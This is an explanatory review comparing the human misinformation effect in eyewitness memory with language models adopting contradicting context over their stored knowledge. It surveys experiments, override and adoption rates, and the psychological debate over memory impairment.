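# When context overrides a language model's stored knowledge, compared with the misinformation effect in human memory

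## How are conflicts between memory and new information studied in people and in models?

The misinformation effect is a drop in the accuracy of people's memory of an event after they encounter false information about it. For example, someone who sees a car halt at a stop sign and later reads an account that mentions a yield sign may report having seen a yield sign. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) traces the research to the early 1970s, when the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus turned from studying general knowledge to studying the memory of witnesses. A meta-analysis, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, pooled 480 of the many hundreds of studies that followed, with 59,079 participants, and found an average effect of 0.735 standard deviations. That is large for psychology, though the size varied greatly between studies.

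Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to behave similarly. A model picks up facts during training, and they stay in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its stored knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) uses the field's usual term, parametric knowledge. The context is the text a model has when it answers, such as a document, a user's statement or the earlier conversation. A model's original answer is the one it gives when it has only the question. If the context also includes a contradicting text, meaning one that supports a different answer, the model often switches to that answer, whether the text is true or false.

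The comparison is limited because a witness sees an episode only once, perhaps for a few seconds, while a fact like the capital of Poland has usually appeared many times in a model's training data, in many wordings. Most model experiments are therefore closer to a test of a person's general knowledge than to a test of eyewitness memory. A condition that affects a faint memory of a road sign may not affect a model's knowledge that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

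The other difference concerns what counts as a mistake. In a memory experiment, following the false account is always an error, because the question is what the witness saw. A model that follows a text may be doing what its user needs, so a high rate of following texts is a problem only when the texts are wrong. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model whose training ended before that match ought to drop its stored answer when the context reports the result. A model that always kept its stored answers would be useless for anything that had changed since its training.

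### The memory experiment

In the standard memory experiment, participants first witness an event, usually in slides or on film. They then receive post-event information, such as a questionnaire or a written account, which contains a false detail for some participants. Finally, they take a memory test about the event.

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) describes the classic misinformation experiment. In the first experiment, 195 students watched 30 colour slides, for about three seconds each, in which a red Datsun turns at an intersection and knocks down a pedestrian. Roughly half saw the car at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign" or, in the other version, at the yield sign. This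 question named the sign they had seen for 95 students and the wrong sign for the other 100. Nothing drew attention to the false detail, because the question was about something else. After 20 minutes on an unrelated short story, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one in each pair that they had seen before.

Students chose the right slide 75% of the time when their question had named the right sign, and 41% of the time when it had named the wrong one. Students with no memory of the sign would score 50% by guessing, so forgetting alone cannot explain the 41%. The question must have led some students to choose the wrong slide, although the shortfall below 50% was small and only just significant.

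The 34-point gap overstates the harm, because the 75% group had just read a correct reminder. In a later experiment with 30 participants per group, Loftus and colleagues included a group that read nothing about the sign. In that group, 19 people chose correctly (63%), compared with 13 of the misled (43%) and 21 of the reminded (70%). Another experiment used different slides and details, such as a pair of skis against a tree that became a shovel in the written account. Accuracy was 70.8% without information and 55.3% after false information. For these materials, a loss of 15 to 20 points is a fairer estimate than 34.

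It is also unclear how many students had taken in the sign to begin with. Loftus and colleagues showed the slides to 90 other people, handed them a sketch of the scene and asked them to fill in whatever they remembered. Only 45% drew or named the correct sign. Some of the others may have known it and left it out. But for a student who never registered the sign, Question 17 contradicted nothing and simply filled a gap. (Whether the memory survives in students who did register it is a question psychologists still argue about.)

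The 1978 paper contains an early hint that well-known facts behave differently, too. Loftus and colleagues found that false information did more damage when it came just before the test than when it came just after the event. Dooling and Christiaansen had found the opposite in an experiment where the later information was the name of a famous person whom participants already knew a lot about. Loftus and colleagues admitted that nobody had an appealing explanation.

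Later researchers kept the three stages and improved the controls. Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024), in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, showed participants a 22-minute film clip of a jewel burglary, tested them on 24 details, played them a spoken retelling and tested them again. In the film, a rope was secured to an umbrella. The retelling mentioned an umbrella for some participants, "an object" for others and a bucket for the rest. The experimenters counted how often people chose a wrong detail, such as the bucket, after hearing it and how often they chose one without hearing it, since a few will pick it anyway.

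In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the 1978 experiments online, using an accident filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto and statements from co-witnesses instead of the questionnaire. As in the original, misled participants reported the correct traffic sign less often than controls.

### The model experiment

The matching experiment on a model takes three steps: ask a question with no text, insert a contradicting text, and ask again. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used about the simplest prompt there could be:

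"The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?"

If a prompt says that the capital of Poland is London, a model that answers "Warsaw" has kept to its stored knowledge, and one that answers "London" has followed the context. Yu and colleagues paired every country with every other country's capital, which made 62,992 prompts, and ran them on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. They also counted how often each country appeared in Pythia's training data, some 210 million documents, which psychologists cannot do for a witness's past experience. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model answered with the real capital.

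The results are hard to interpret unless the model is first asked the question without the text. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models and added other kinds of fact, including who wrote particular books. When a sentence named the wrong author, the smaller models almost never gave the right one, which looks as if the context completely overrode their stored knowledge. But without the sentence, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters got 0% of the authors right, so they had no correct answer to override. For capitals, models with 1.4 billion parameters or more got at least 85% right without the sentence, so there the context did conflict with stored knowledge. The small models tested on authors are like the student who never noticed the road sign, except that the experimenter can check whether a model could answer correctly before it was given the text.

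An experimenter can also test what a model already knows without affecting later tests, because a new session keeps no trace of the previous one. In people, earlier research found that a first memory test typically increases susceptibility to the misinformation that follows. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked a model each question alone in one session and with a contradicting sentence in another. In a further version, Jeripity Venkata deliberately left the model's first answer in the conversation, then said that a new source disagreed and asked again.

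| | Witnesses | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the original answer | One event, seen once | Training data, where most facts recur |
| Check on the original answer | A control group, or a first test that may affect the second | The same question without the text, in a separate session |
| New information | Questionnaire, retelling or co-witness statement | Sentence, passage, search result or user's claim |
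| At the final question | The new information is out of sight | The new information is still in the context |
| Following a false text | Always an error | An error, unless the task is to report what the text states |

The bottom row of the table shows a weakness of the Poland prompt. The students in 1978 had clear instructions to pick the slide they had seen, but the prompt doesn't specify whether a model should correct the sentence about London or accept it as a premise. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Jeripity Venkata removed it in a separate test by adding an instruction. A model should answer London when instructed to use only the document, and Warsaw when instructed to use its own knowledge.

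Recent experiments use more natural material. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, wrote three news-style passages of similar length for each of 3,629 questions about dated events. One question asks which caucus two members of the US Congress tried to form in April 2021. The true passage supports the America First Caucus, the false one supports a "Freedom First Caucus", and the third leaves the answer open. These versions closely match the umbrella, the bucket and the unnamed object in the burglary study. Models may also decline to answer, which the students given pairs of slides could not do. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, let models run their own web searches but altered the results before the models received them. A model that looked up Germany's chancellor might read that it was Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office.

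### Counting the answers

Two easily confused rates describe the outcome. The adoption rate is how often the model gives the text's proposed answer across all cases. The override rate is how often it does so on questions it answered correctly without the text.

In an invented example, two models each answer 100 questions, first on their own and then with a false text for each question. Model A answers 60 correctly on its own. With the texts, it adopts the false answer on 20 of those 60 and on 30 of the other 40, so its adoption rate is 50% (50 of 100) and its override rate is 33% (20 of 60). Model B answers 90 correctly on its own, then adopts the false answer on 42 of those 90 and on 8 of the other 10. Its adoption rate is also 50%, but its override rate is 47% (42 of 90), and it replaces more than twice as many correct answers with false ones as Model A does.

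Yang and colleagues make the same point about search tools. People give models search tools to supply information the models lack, so a high adoption rate alone does not show that a model relies on its tool too much. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a study of misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, also warns that the unrestricted rate can overstate how often models abandon an answer, because it includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. In the 1978 experiment, 59% of the misled students chose the sign their question had named. This is only an adoption rate. An override rate can't be computed because nobody tested the students before the questionnaire.

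Override rates also depend on what a study counts as knowledge. Yang and colleagues require at least two correct answers in three attempts without the tool, while Lai and Huang use a single answer. A single answer may be a lucky guess, which is presumably easier to override than knowledge, so small differences in override rates between studies deserve little weight.

Both rates depend only on which answer was given. A model also assigns a probability to each possible answer, so an experimenter can measure how much a text changed those probabilities. A convenient scale for this is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is a probability. A probability of 0.9 gives odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and log-odds of about 2.20. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.1 gives about −2.20.

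On this scale independent pieces of evidence add up. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the rule to language models in this form:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the preference between two answers before the text arrives, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the text if one answer were true, divided by its probability if the other were. If a model puts 90% on Warsaw and 10% on London, and is then given a text that would be 20 times as likely if London were the capital, the natural log odds for Warsaw fall from 2.20 by 3.00 to −0.80, which is a probability of 31%.

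Unlike an ideal reasoner, actual models also discount the preference they started with. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the discount factor the prior weight and found values between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models, where a weight of 1 would mean no discount. With a weight of 0.5, the 2.20 in the example shrinks to 1.10 before the addition, and Warsaw's probability ends up at 13%.

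### Retrieved documents, and texts that disagree with each other

Outside the laboratory, text that contradicts a model's stored knowledge often reaches it through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection, such as the web or a company's files, for passages relevant to the user's question and copies them into the context before the model answers. The model's weights do not change. Developers use RAG because stored knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date, and retraining a model is expensive. The model has to use a passage when it is right and resist it when it is wrong, as Lai and Huang put it, but it often has little besides its stored knowledge to tell which passages are right.

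An override rate measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when a text contradicts it, not how often real searches produce such a conflict. A rate of 40% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of answers from a RAG system are wrong. Augenstein reports that conflicts with stored knowledge were rare when her group collected evidence for checking real claims, and that artificial datasets exaggerate their influence.

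A search also tends to return several passages, which may contradict each other. Researchers call a clash between a text and stored knowledge a context-memory conflict, and a clash between two texts an inter-context conflict. The Poland prompt is purely a context-memory conflict. *MisleadQA* (2026) tests both kinds on the same questions. Models first see a misleading text alone, then the misleading text together with a correct one, in both orders. The resulting rates measure different things, because a model that sees only the misleading text can reach the right answer only from its stored knowledge, while a model that sees both texts can copy an answer it never knew from the correct one.

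## How often do models follow a text that contradicts what they know?

Two early studies found nearly opposite results. In the 2021 study, models often kept their own answer when a passage contradicted it, while in the 2023 study they nearly always adopted the passage's answer. The studies used different texts, models and ways of counting. In later experiments, rewording the prompt was enough to shift the rate at which models followed the text across almost the whole range from 0 to 100%.

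### The early disagreement

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked who the US fought in World War I, the model still answered Germany.

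Their main model was T5, an older language model that they trained further to answer questions from a passage. They counted only questions it had answered correctly from the unedited passage. After training on Natural Questions, a general question set, T5 rarely gave the swapped-in name more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases.

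In many other cases, the model gave neither the passage's answer nor its original one. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these cases and found that the model had made up its answer in nearly half. For example, when a passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the model answered "the oiled bird". So a model that doesn't follow the text hasn't necessarily kept its original answer.

It is also unclear how much stored knowledge was involved, because a model that answers correctly from the unedited passage may have copied the answer from it. T5 kept the original answer much more often when that answer had appeared in its training set. Among cases in which it gave either the original name or the substitute, it gave the original 27.1% of the time for those questions and 1.5% of the time for the rest. Adding edited passages to the training set was enough for Longpre and colleagues to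 reduce the 27.1% to 1.9%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a passage makes it too odd to be convincing. One of their edited texts reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. anyway. So they had ChatGPT write new passages supporting a different answer. One states that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions the royal palace there and the government's official website.

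Models that had held out against swapped names, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, mostly gave in to the fluent passages. The exact figures come from a test with two fluent passages against the model's answer and none for it. On PopQA, a set of questions about particular people, places and works, the eight models kept their own answer in 1.7% to 15.8% of cases. The figure was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. On StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions take several steps of reasoning, the range was 2.6% to 44.9%. (These percentages leave out replies of "uncertain".)

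The same models were given both kinds of text, so the difference must come from the texts. Coherence may not be the only reason, though, because the new passages also contained more (invented) evidence. In another test, Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its own answer and one contradicting it. ChatGPT chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time, but only 18.8% of the time when they cut the opposing passage down to a bare statement of that answer.

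These figures aren't override rates either, because Xie and colleagues kept questions that the models had originally got wrong. GPT-4 answered only 50.8% of the PopQA questions correctly without a text, and on the rest the contradicting passage could be right. In one case, the original answer named the wrong producer of the film *The Cardinal* and the passage named the right one, so following the passage was an improvement. Models also sometimes had good reason to reject the passage. Xie and colleagues checked 50 cases in which a model kept its original answer, and 34 of them involved an ambiguous passage, a question that gave away its answer, or a claim against common sense, such as that snow is black.

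### A text alone, a text after an answer, and an instruction

Jeripity Venkata tried to reconcile the two studies, saying that models kept their answer 47% of the time in one and followed the text 96% of the time in the other. Neither number is a good summary. Longpre and colleagues don't report a 47% average, and the 96% matches ChatGPT's result on PopQA rather than an average over eight models.

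The proposed explanation is that researchers have been comparing three different situations. In the first, the model's context contains only the contradicting text and the question. In the second, the model has already given its own answer when the text arrives. In the third, the prompt names the source that the model should use. Jeripity Venkata tested all three on five models, using 450 PopQA questions split into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The contradicting text was a single unqualified sentence naming, for example, the wrong director of a film.

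| Model | Correct with no text | Followed the text alone | Followed it after answering | Followed it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

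Given only the sentence and the question, Claude followed the sentence in 446 of 450 cases (99.1%). This adoption rate covers all the questions, and Claude had originally answered only 234 of them correctly. Even if all four exceptions were among those 234, Claude gave up more than 98% of its correct answers.

When the model's own answer was already in the conversation, the rate of following the contradicting text dropped to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's rate dropped furthest, to 53.4%, but it kept its original answer in only about a fifth of cases and often hedged or gave a third answer instead.

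A weaker version reminded the model, within a single message, of what it had said. This made little difference to Claude (94.2%) and none to GPT-5.5 (98.2%). For this version, Jeripity Venkata also separated out the questions that each model had originally answered correctly. The true override rates on these questions were 98.2% for GPT-5.5, 96.2% for Gemini, 93.2% for Claude, 77.5% for DeepSeek and 56.6% for Llama. Llama followed the sentence 83.0% of the time on questions it had originally got wrong, so its overall adoption rate of 70.0% is well above its override rate. For GPT-5.5, the two rates are practically the same.

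How well known the subject was made a difference mainly after the model had answered. Claude then followed the text on 95.3% of the least-viewed third of subjects and 71.7% of the most-viewed third. Llama went from 84.6% to 53.8%, and Gemini hardly changed. In a regression, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of following by 31% to 40%, depending on the model, though Gemini's effect did not survive every check. With the text alone, every model except Llama followed it at least 94% of the time even for the most-viewed subjects. (In discussing safety, Jeripity Venkata gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate on well-known facts after it has answered. According to the paper's own results, that is the rate for obscure facts, and the one for well-known facts is 71.0%.)

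Models may have resisted some of the false claims because they were implausible, even if they didn't know the right answer. Jeripity Venkata drew the false answers at random from the same category, so some were absurd. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008, to a director who had died in 1954.

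Most of the 60 sentences that Llama resisted in the text-alone test were not absurd, and Llama resisted them because it knew the answer. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions, the link between popularity and resistance fell from 0.34 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but remained statistically significant. This is a severe test because it removes the real resistance along with the absurd claims. In any study that draws its false answers this way, the experimenter can mistake a model's resistance to an absurd claim for a sign that the fact is well protected.

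Instructions had the largest effect. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. With the first instruction, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. With the second, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, though that prompt also mentioned that the document might contain errors, so it was partly a warning. Claude's 99.1% without an instruction therefore doesn't mean that its own answers had become unavailable, since it may have taken the sentence as a premise.

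The percentages for the own-knowledge instruction exclude the many replies that gave neither answer. The breakdown by popularity implies that Gemini's 11.8% is 6 of 51 replies, and that its other 49 replies gave neither answer. Over all 100 questions, the five models followed the sentence between 5 and 63 times.

An instruction to rely on stored knowledge may also work less well when the contradicting text is more plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 this instruction along with full passages instead of a single sentence. The model picked its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible case for another answer, and 33.7% when the case was plausible. In one example, a model believes that a boulder carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The plausible alternative is that Mars's gravity made them, and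 the implausible one is that a dance party did. The plausible passages came from datasets in which a question has more than one defensible answer, so changing answers was not always a mistake.

Sun and colleagues also found the opposite failure. When told to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its stored knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with what it knew. Contradictions made little difference when the task was just to copy out a sentence.

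Some of Jeripity Venkata's framework restates these earlier studies. Xie and colleagues had already attributed the disagreement with Longpre's group to incoherent swaps and had tested that explanation. Jeripity Venkata never varied coherence, as the paper acknowledges. The distinction between tasks that call for the text and tasks that call for stored knowledge comes from Sun and colleagues. The experiments on committing to an answer and the measurements on these five models are new.

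The framework is also a little too flexible. Jeripity Venkata designed the one-message reminder as a case of competing answers. When it barely affected the commercial models, the paper suggested that such prompts might belong with the text-alone cases instead. If prompts are classified by their results, no result can count against the framework.

### Size, training and the wording of the question

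Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capital-city experiment of Yu and colleagues on 31 models and found that much smaller changes to the prompt can matter as much as an explicit instruction. They followed the same false sentence ("The capital of Poland is London") with either the original question or one of four unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Poland is" or "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

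Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, favoured the real capital 0% of the time after the question, 71% after the plain unfinished sentence and 95% after "Of course". The false claim was the same in all three cases. "Of course" sounds like the start of a correction, so the model may have been continuing the text sensibly.

This swing of 95 points is the largest for any of the 31 models. The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 80 points, but that figure appears to come from a separate test of only the Pythia models, whose result it matches. That test measured how often the models favoured the false capital, with and without unrelated text before the question. The old GPT-2 models moved by only 7 to 16 points.

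The models' answers also depended on the kind of fact. With the standard question, the models gave the original answer 58% of the time for a country's official language, 30% for capitals and 7% for a company's founder or headquarters.

Larger models kept the original answer more often. The correlation with size was 0.53 across all six kinds of fact, where 1 would mean that a larger model always kept more. Longpre and colleagues had found the same trend in T5. When T5 gave one of the two competing answers, the original's share rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

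Part of the correlation arises because larger models know more and so have more answers to keep. That can't be the whole explanation for capitals, because most of the models knew them and the correlation was still 0.48. The trend isn't smooth, though. In the Pythia family, the share of cases favouring the false capital fell from 96% in the smallest model to 29% at 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size that Yu and colleagues had tested. It was 54% at 6.9 billion and 51% at 12 billion. The trend also doesn't predict much about commercial models. GPT-5.5, presumably far larger than any of these, followed Jeripity Venkata's sentences 98.4% of the time.

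Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. On average, it made Qwen3 models 12.7 points less likely to keep the original answer, the Instruct version of Mistral's Ministral-3 20.9 points more likely, and the Reasoning version 5.0 points less likely. For book authors, the 8-billion-parameter models moved by about 60 points in opposite directions. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text without the usual chat format and let it write at most ten tokens (words or parts of words), which left reasoning models no space to reason. These numbers may therefore not hold for ordinary use.

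The effect of a coherent passage was much more consistent. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the text more often, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model rose from 39% to 97%, while the largest version of GPT-2 was already at 93% and had little room to rise. Together with the results of Xie and colleagues, this makes coherent, detailed text the best-supported influence on the rate so far.

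The passage is also longer than the sentence, so the researchers tested whether length alone would have the same effect. They kept the bare false sentence and put a paragraph about plant cells between it and the question. In Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the share favouring the false capital from 29% to 93%. When they moved the paragraph in front of the false sentence, the share was only 41%. In other model families, the paragraph often lowered the share, by 28 percentage points in one Qwen3 model and by 39 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. So length could explain the effect of a coherent passage in Pythia, but not in general.

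The smallest models may simply repeat the answer a text names, even when the text says that answer is wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false sentence to say that the capital is *not* London. Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model then favoured the city named in the sentence 9% of the time, down from 51%. The 160-million-parameter model still favoured it 97% of the time, about the same as before.

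The results also conflict on which false answers models are more likely to adopt. Yu and colleagues found that a model was less likely to adopt a false capital that was common in its training data, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir in Micronesia. Longpre and colleagues found the reverse with people's names. On questions close to its training data, T5 was more likely to adopt a famous person's name than an obscure person's. The studies' tasks and models differ too much to tell why the results conflict.

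Yu and colleagues changed this rate by altering a model's internals. The 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia has 384 attention heads, small components that carry information from one word to another. When the researchers rescaled the output of a single head, the model gave the false capital 88% of the time and the real one 4% of the time. Pushing the model toward the real capital was harder, and rescaling these heads did not work equally well on other tasks.

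### What one override rate can mean

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, come closest to a clean measure of how often recent models follow a text over what they know. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and kept only questions on psychology, economics or health that all five reliably answered correctly without a text. They then added an encyclopedia-style document that supported a wrong answer. The models chose the document's answer in most cases, and most often in psychology. GPT and Claude kept their own answers more often than the other three.

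The models had shown that they knew the answers, so ignorance can't explain this result. But in the same study, the results depended heavily on the test set. The models again followed the text in most cases on ConflictQA, an existing set of contradicting passages, but not on FaithEval, whose passages make openly counterfactual claims. Results vary just as widely in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), which tests a way of steering models toward one source or the other. Before any steering, the output matched the answer in the context 27.4% of the time on one test set and 81.7% on another.

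People also sometimes treat a fall in accuracy as if it were an override rate. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models the database facts needed to answer a question, and then replaced them with facts about something unrelated. The models' score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.627 to 0.231. It looks as if the wrong facts had overridden most of what the models knew. But with no facts at all they scored only 0.299, so nearly all of the loss came from taking the right facts away. The wrong facts themselves cost 0.068, and in two of the six models they cost nothing. (Unrelated facts are a gentler test than a text that argues for a specific wrong answer.)

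Even the test without a text can mislead. When Canedo told the models to use only the provided facts and then provided none, they scored 0.035, compared with 0.299 without that instruction. They had followed the instruction, but an experimenter could easily conclude that they knew almost nothing. An earlier version of Canedo's analysis used the instruction in only one of the two conditions, which made the database facts look harmful on harder questions. Canedo retracted that finding.

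An override rate therefore applies only to the model, questions, kind of text and prompt used in the experiment. It can still be used to compare two models, or two kinds of text, if everything else stays the same. It can also show that a failure is possible. Luo and colleagues show that recent models can abandon answers they reliably know when a document looks respectable.

The rate at which models follow a contradicting text can't show, on its own, whether following it was a mistake or how often a search system would go wrong. Readers can learn very little from a claim like "models follow the context 60% of the time" unless they also see the prompt. Using the same false sentences, a researcher could report that the context overrides nearly all or nearly none of Qwen3-14B's knowledge of capital cities, depending on how the last line of the prompt begins.

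## Does the new information erase the original answer?

When a person or a model gives a wrong answer after reading a text that contradicts the right one, the error doesn't show what happened to the right answer. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether false information destroys a witness's original memory, makes it harder to recall or leaves it unchanged. Text in a language model's context can't erase stored knowledge, because reading it doesn't change the model's weights. Training a model on false documents does change them, which makes the comparison with human memory closer.

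### What may have happened to the witness's memory

Loftus and Hoffman (1989), in *Misinformation and Memory*, imagine a man called Mike who sees a robber take a hammer from a hardware store. Another customer, Maria, tells him that she saw the robber take a screwdriver. When the police ask which it was, Mike says "Screwdriver." (The names are presumably a joke about Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza, the main critics of Loftus's theory.)

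Mike could have reached this answer in four ways. He may never have noticed the hammer and just repeated what Maria said. He may remember both tools but trust Maria's memory more than his own. He may have guessed because he remembers neither tool. Or Maria's remark may have damaged his memory of the hammer.

In the 1970s, Loftus favoured the view that the new detail overwrites the old one, so the original is gone. This went against the textbook view that stored memories are permanent. Other psychologists agreed that the false detail interferes with memory, but thought that the original survives beside it and becomes harder to retrieve. Older experiments with word lists suggested the same. People who learned one response to a word and then a second got worse at giving the first, but some could still produce both when asked.

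In 1985, McCloskey and Zaragoza argued that neither theory was needed to explain the evidence. Many witnesses never store the detail, and they may report what they read afterwards. Others may remember the detail but defer to the written account. Both responses lower accuracy without any change to the witness's memory of the event.

### The modified test

McCloskey and Zaragoza showed people slides of a maintenance man who steals a calculator and $20. One slide showed a tool, such as a hammer, and a written account then mentioned a screwdriver. In the standard test, people choose between the hammer and the screwdriver. The modified test replaces the screwdriver with a wrench, which appeared in neither the slides nor the account.

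An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose that 40 of 100 people remember the hammer. If the account says nothing false, those 40 choose the hammer and half of the other 60 guess it, so 70 are right. Now suppose that the account mentions a screwdriver and that only 50 people pass the standard test. At least two stories fit that result:

- All 40 still remember the hammer. Of the 60 who don't, 40 remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it, and the other 20 guess. That gives 40 + 10 = 50.
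- The account wipes out the memory of 20 of the 40, who now choose the screwdriver. The 60 who never remembered the hammer guess as before. That gives 20 + 30 = 50.

When the wrench is the alternative, nobody can choose the tool they read about. In the first story, 40 people remember the hammer and half of the other 60 guess it correctly, so 70 are right, the same as if they had read nothing false. In the second, 20 remember it and half of the other 80 guess it correctly, so only 60 are right.

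| Choice offered | No false information | False information, no memory lost | False information, 20 memories lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer or screwdriver (standard test) | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Hammer or wrench (modified test) | 70 | 70 | 60 |

McCloskey and Zaragoza ran the modified test in six experiments and found no significant difference between misled people and controls. With the standard test, the same materials produced the usual misinformation effect.

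The example also shows that the modified test can understate memory loss. The account destroyed 20 memories, but accuracy fell by only 10 points because half of the people who had lost the memory guessed correctly. In *The Fate of Memory*, Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) accepted that the no-damage theory was plausible but questioned whether the test could settle it.

Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, pooled 44 results from the modified test. Only 14 were statistically significant on their own, but together they showed that misled people did slightly worse, answering correctly 71.7% of the time compared with 75.8% for controls. McCloskey and Zaragoza's own experiments fit this pattern. Misled people did worse in four of the six, and averaged about 71.5% correct compared with 74.5% for controls. That looks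 more like a small effect that each experiment was too weak to detect than like no effect.

If people either remember the item or guess at random, the pooled figures imply that about 52% of controls and 43% of misled people remembered it. So the false information made people about one-sixth less likely to remember the item. The true reduction may be smaller, since Payne and colleagues suspected that researchers had left some results in the opposite direction unpublished. They also found that the false information had a larger effect in experiments where controls remembered more (a correlation of 0.54). Part of that correlation could be a statistical artefact, but it also makes sense because false information can't damage a memory that people never formed.

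### Evidence that both memories can survive

A person can also pass the modified test without remembering the hammer, by knowing that there was no wrench. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, therefore asked 72 students about each item separately. If the slides had shown a can of Coke and the account had mentioned 7-Up, the students said whether they had seen each of Coke, 7-Up and Sunkist, which had appeared in neither the slides nor the account.

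Misled students recognised the original item 43% of the time, compared with 65% for controls, and accepted the item from the account 62% of the time. Both groups correctly rejected the new item 76% of the time, so the account had not made the misled students worse at remembering the scene in general. Among misled students, 19% said they had seen both the Coke and the 7-Up. Some of them were probably just inclined to say yes, since about 10% of controls accepted both the original and an item that nobody had mentioned. For the rest, the new memory had not replaced the old one.

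The 22-point drop in recognition may not all be memory loss. McCloskey and Zaragoza suggested to Tversky and Tuchin that someone who remembers only the 7-Up might deny seeing a Coke because they assume the desk had just one can on it. Tversky and Tuchin replied that the office was cluttered enough for two, and that people rarely reason this way during a long test. They also cited Robert Belli (1989), who asked each person only one question per item and still found a drop. But that doesn't fully answer the objection, since a person who remembers the 7-Up can reject the Coke without being asked about 7-Up. Belli's misled participants were also better than controls at rejecting the new item, as they would be if they reasoned this way.

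Belli tried to separate real memories from other causes of a correct answer. Loftus and Hoffman report that he estimated that 32.6% of control answers and 26% of misled answers came from a real memory of the item. The 6.6-point difference is a fifth of the control figure, close to the one in six implied by the pooled results.

In a later experiment, reported in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (1994), Belli, Lindsay and colleagues told 72 students that the account contained errors and asked them to write down every version of a detail that they remembered. Misled students wrote both the original and the false item in 36 of 144 cases, but they still recalled the original less often than controls did (36.8% against 47.2%).

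About half of that gap could come from guessing. Belli and colleagues gave the same test to 36 people whose slides left out the critical items. These people's guesses would have been right 7.8% of the time as controls and 2.8% as misled participants. When the researchers dropped the items that were easiest to guess, along with two that students rarely recalled, a gap remained (36.5% against 49.0%). But they chose which items to drop after seeing the data, so this result is only suggestive.

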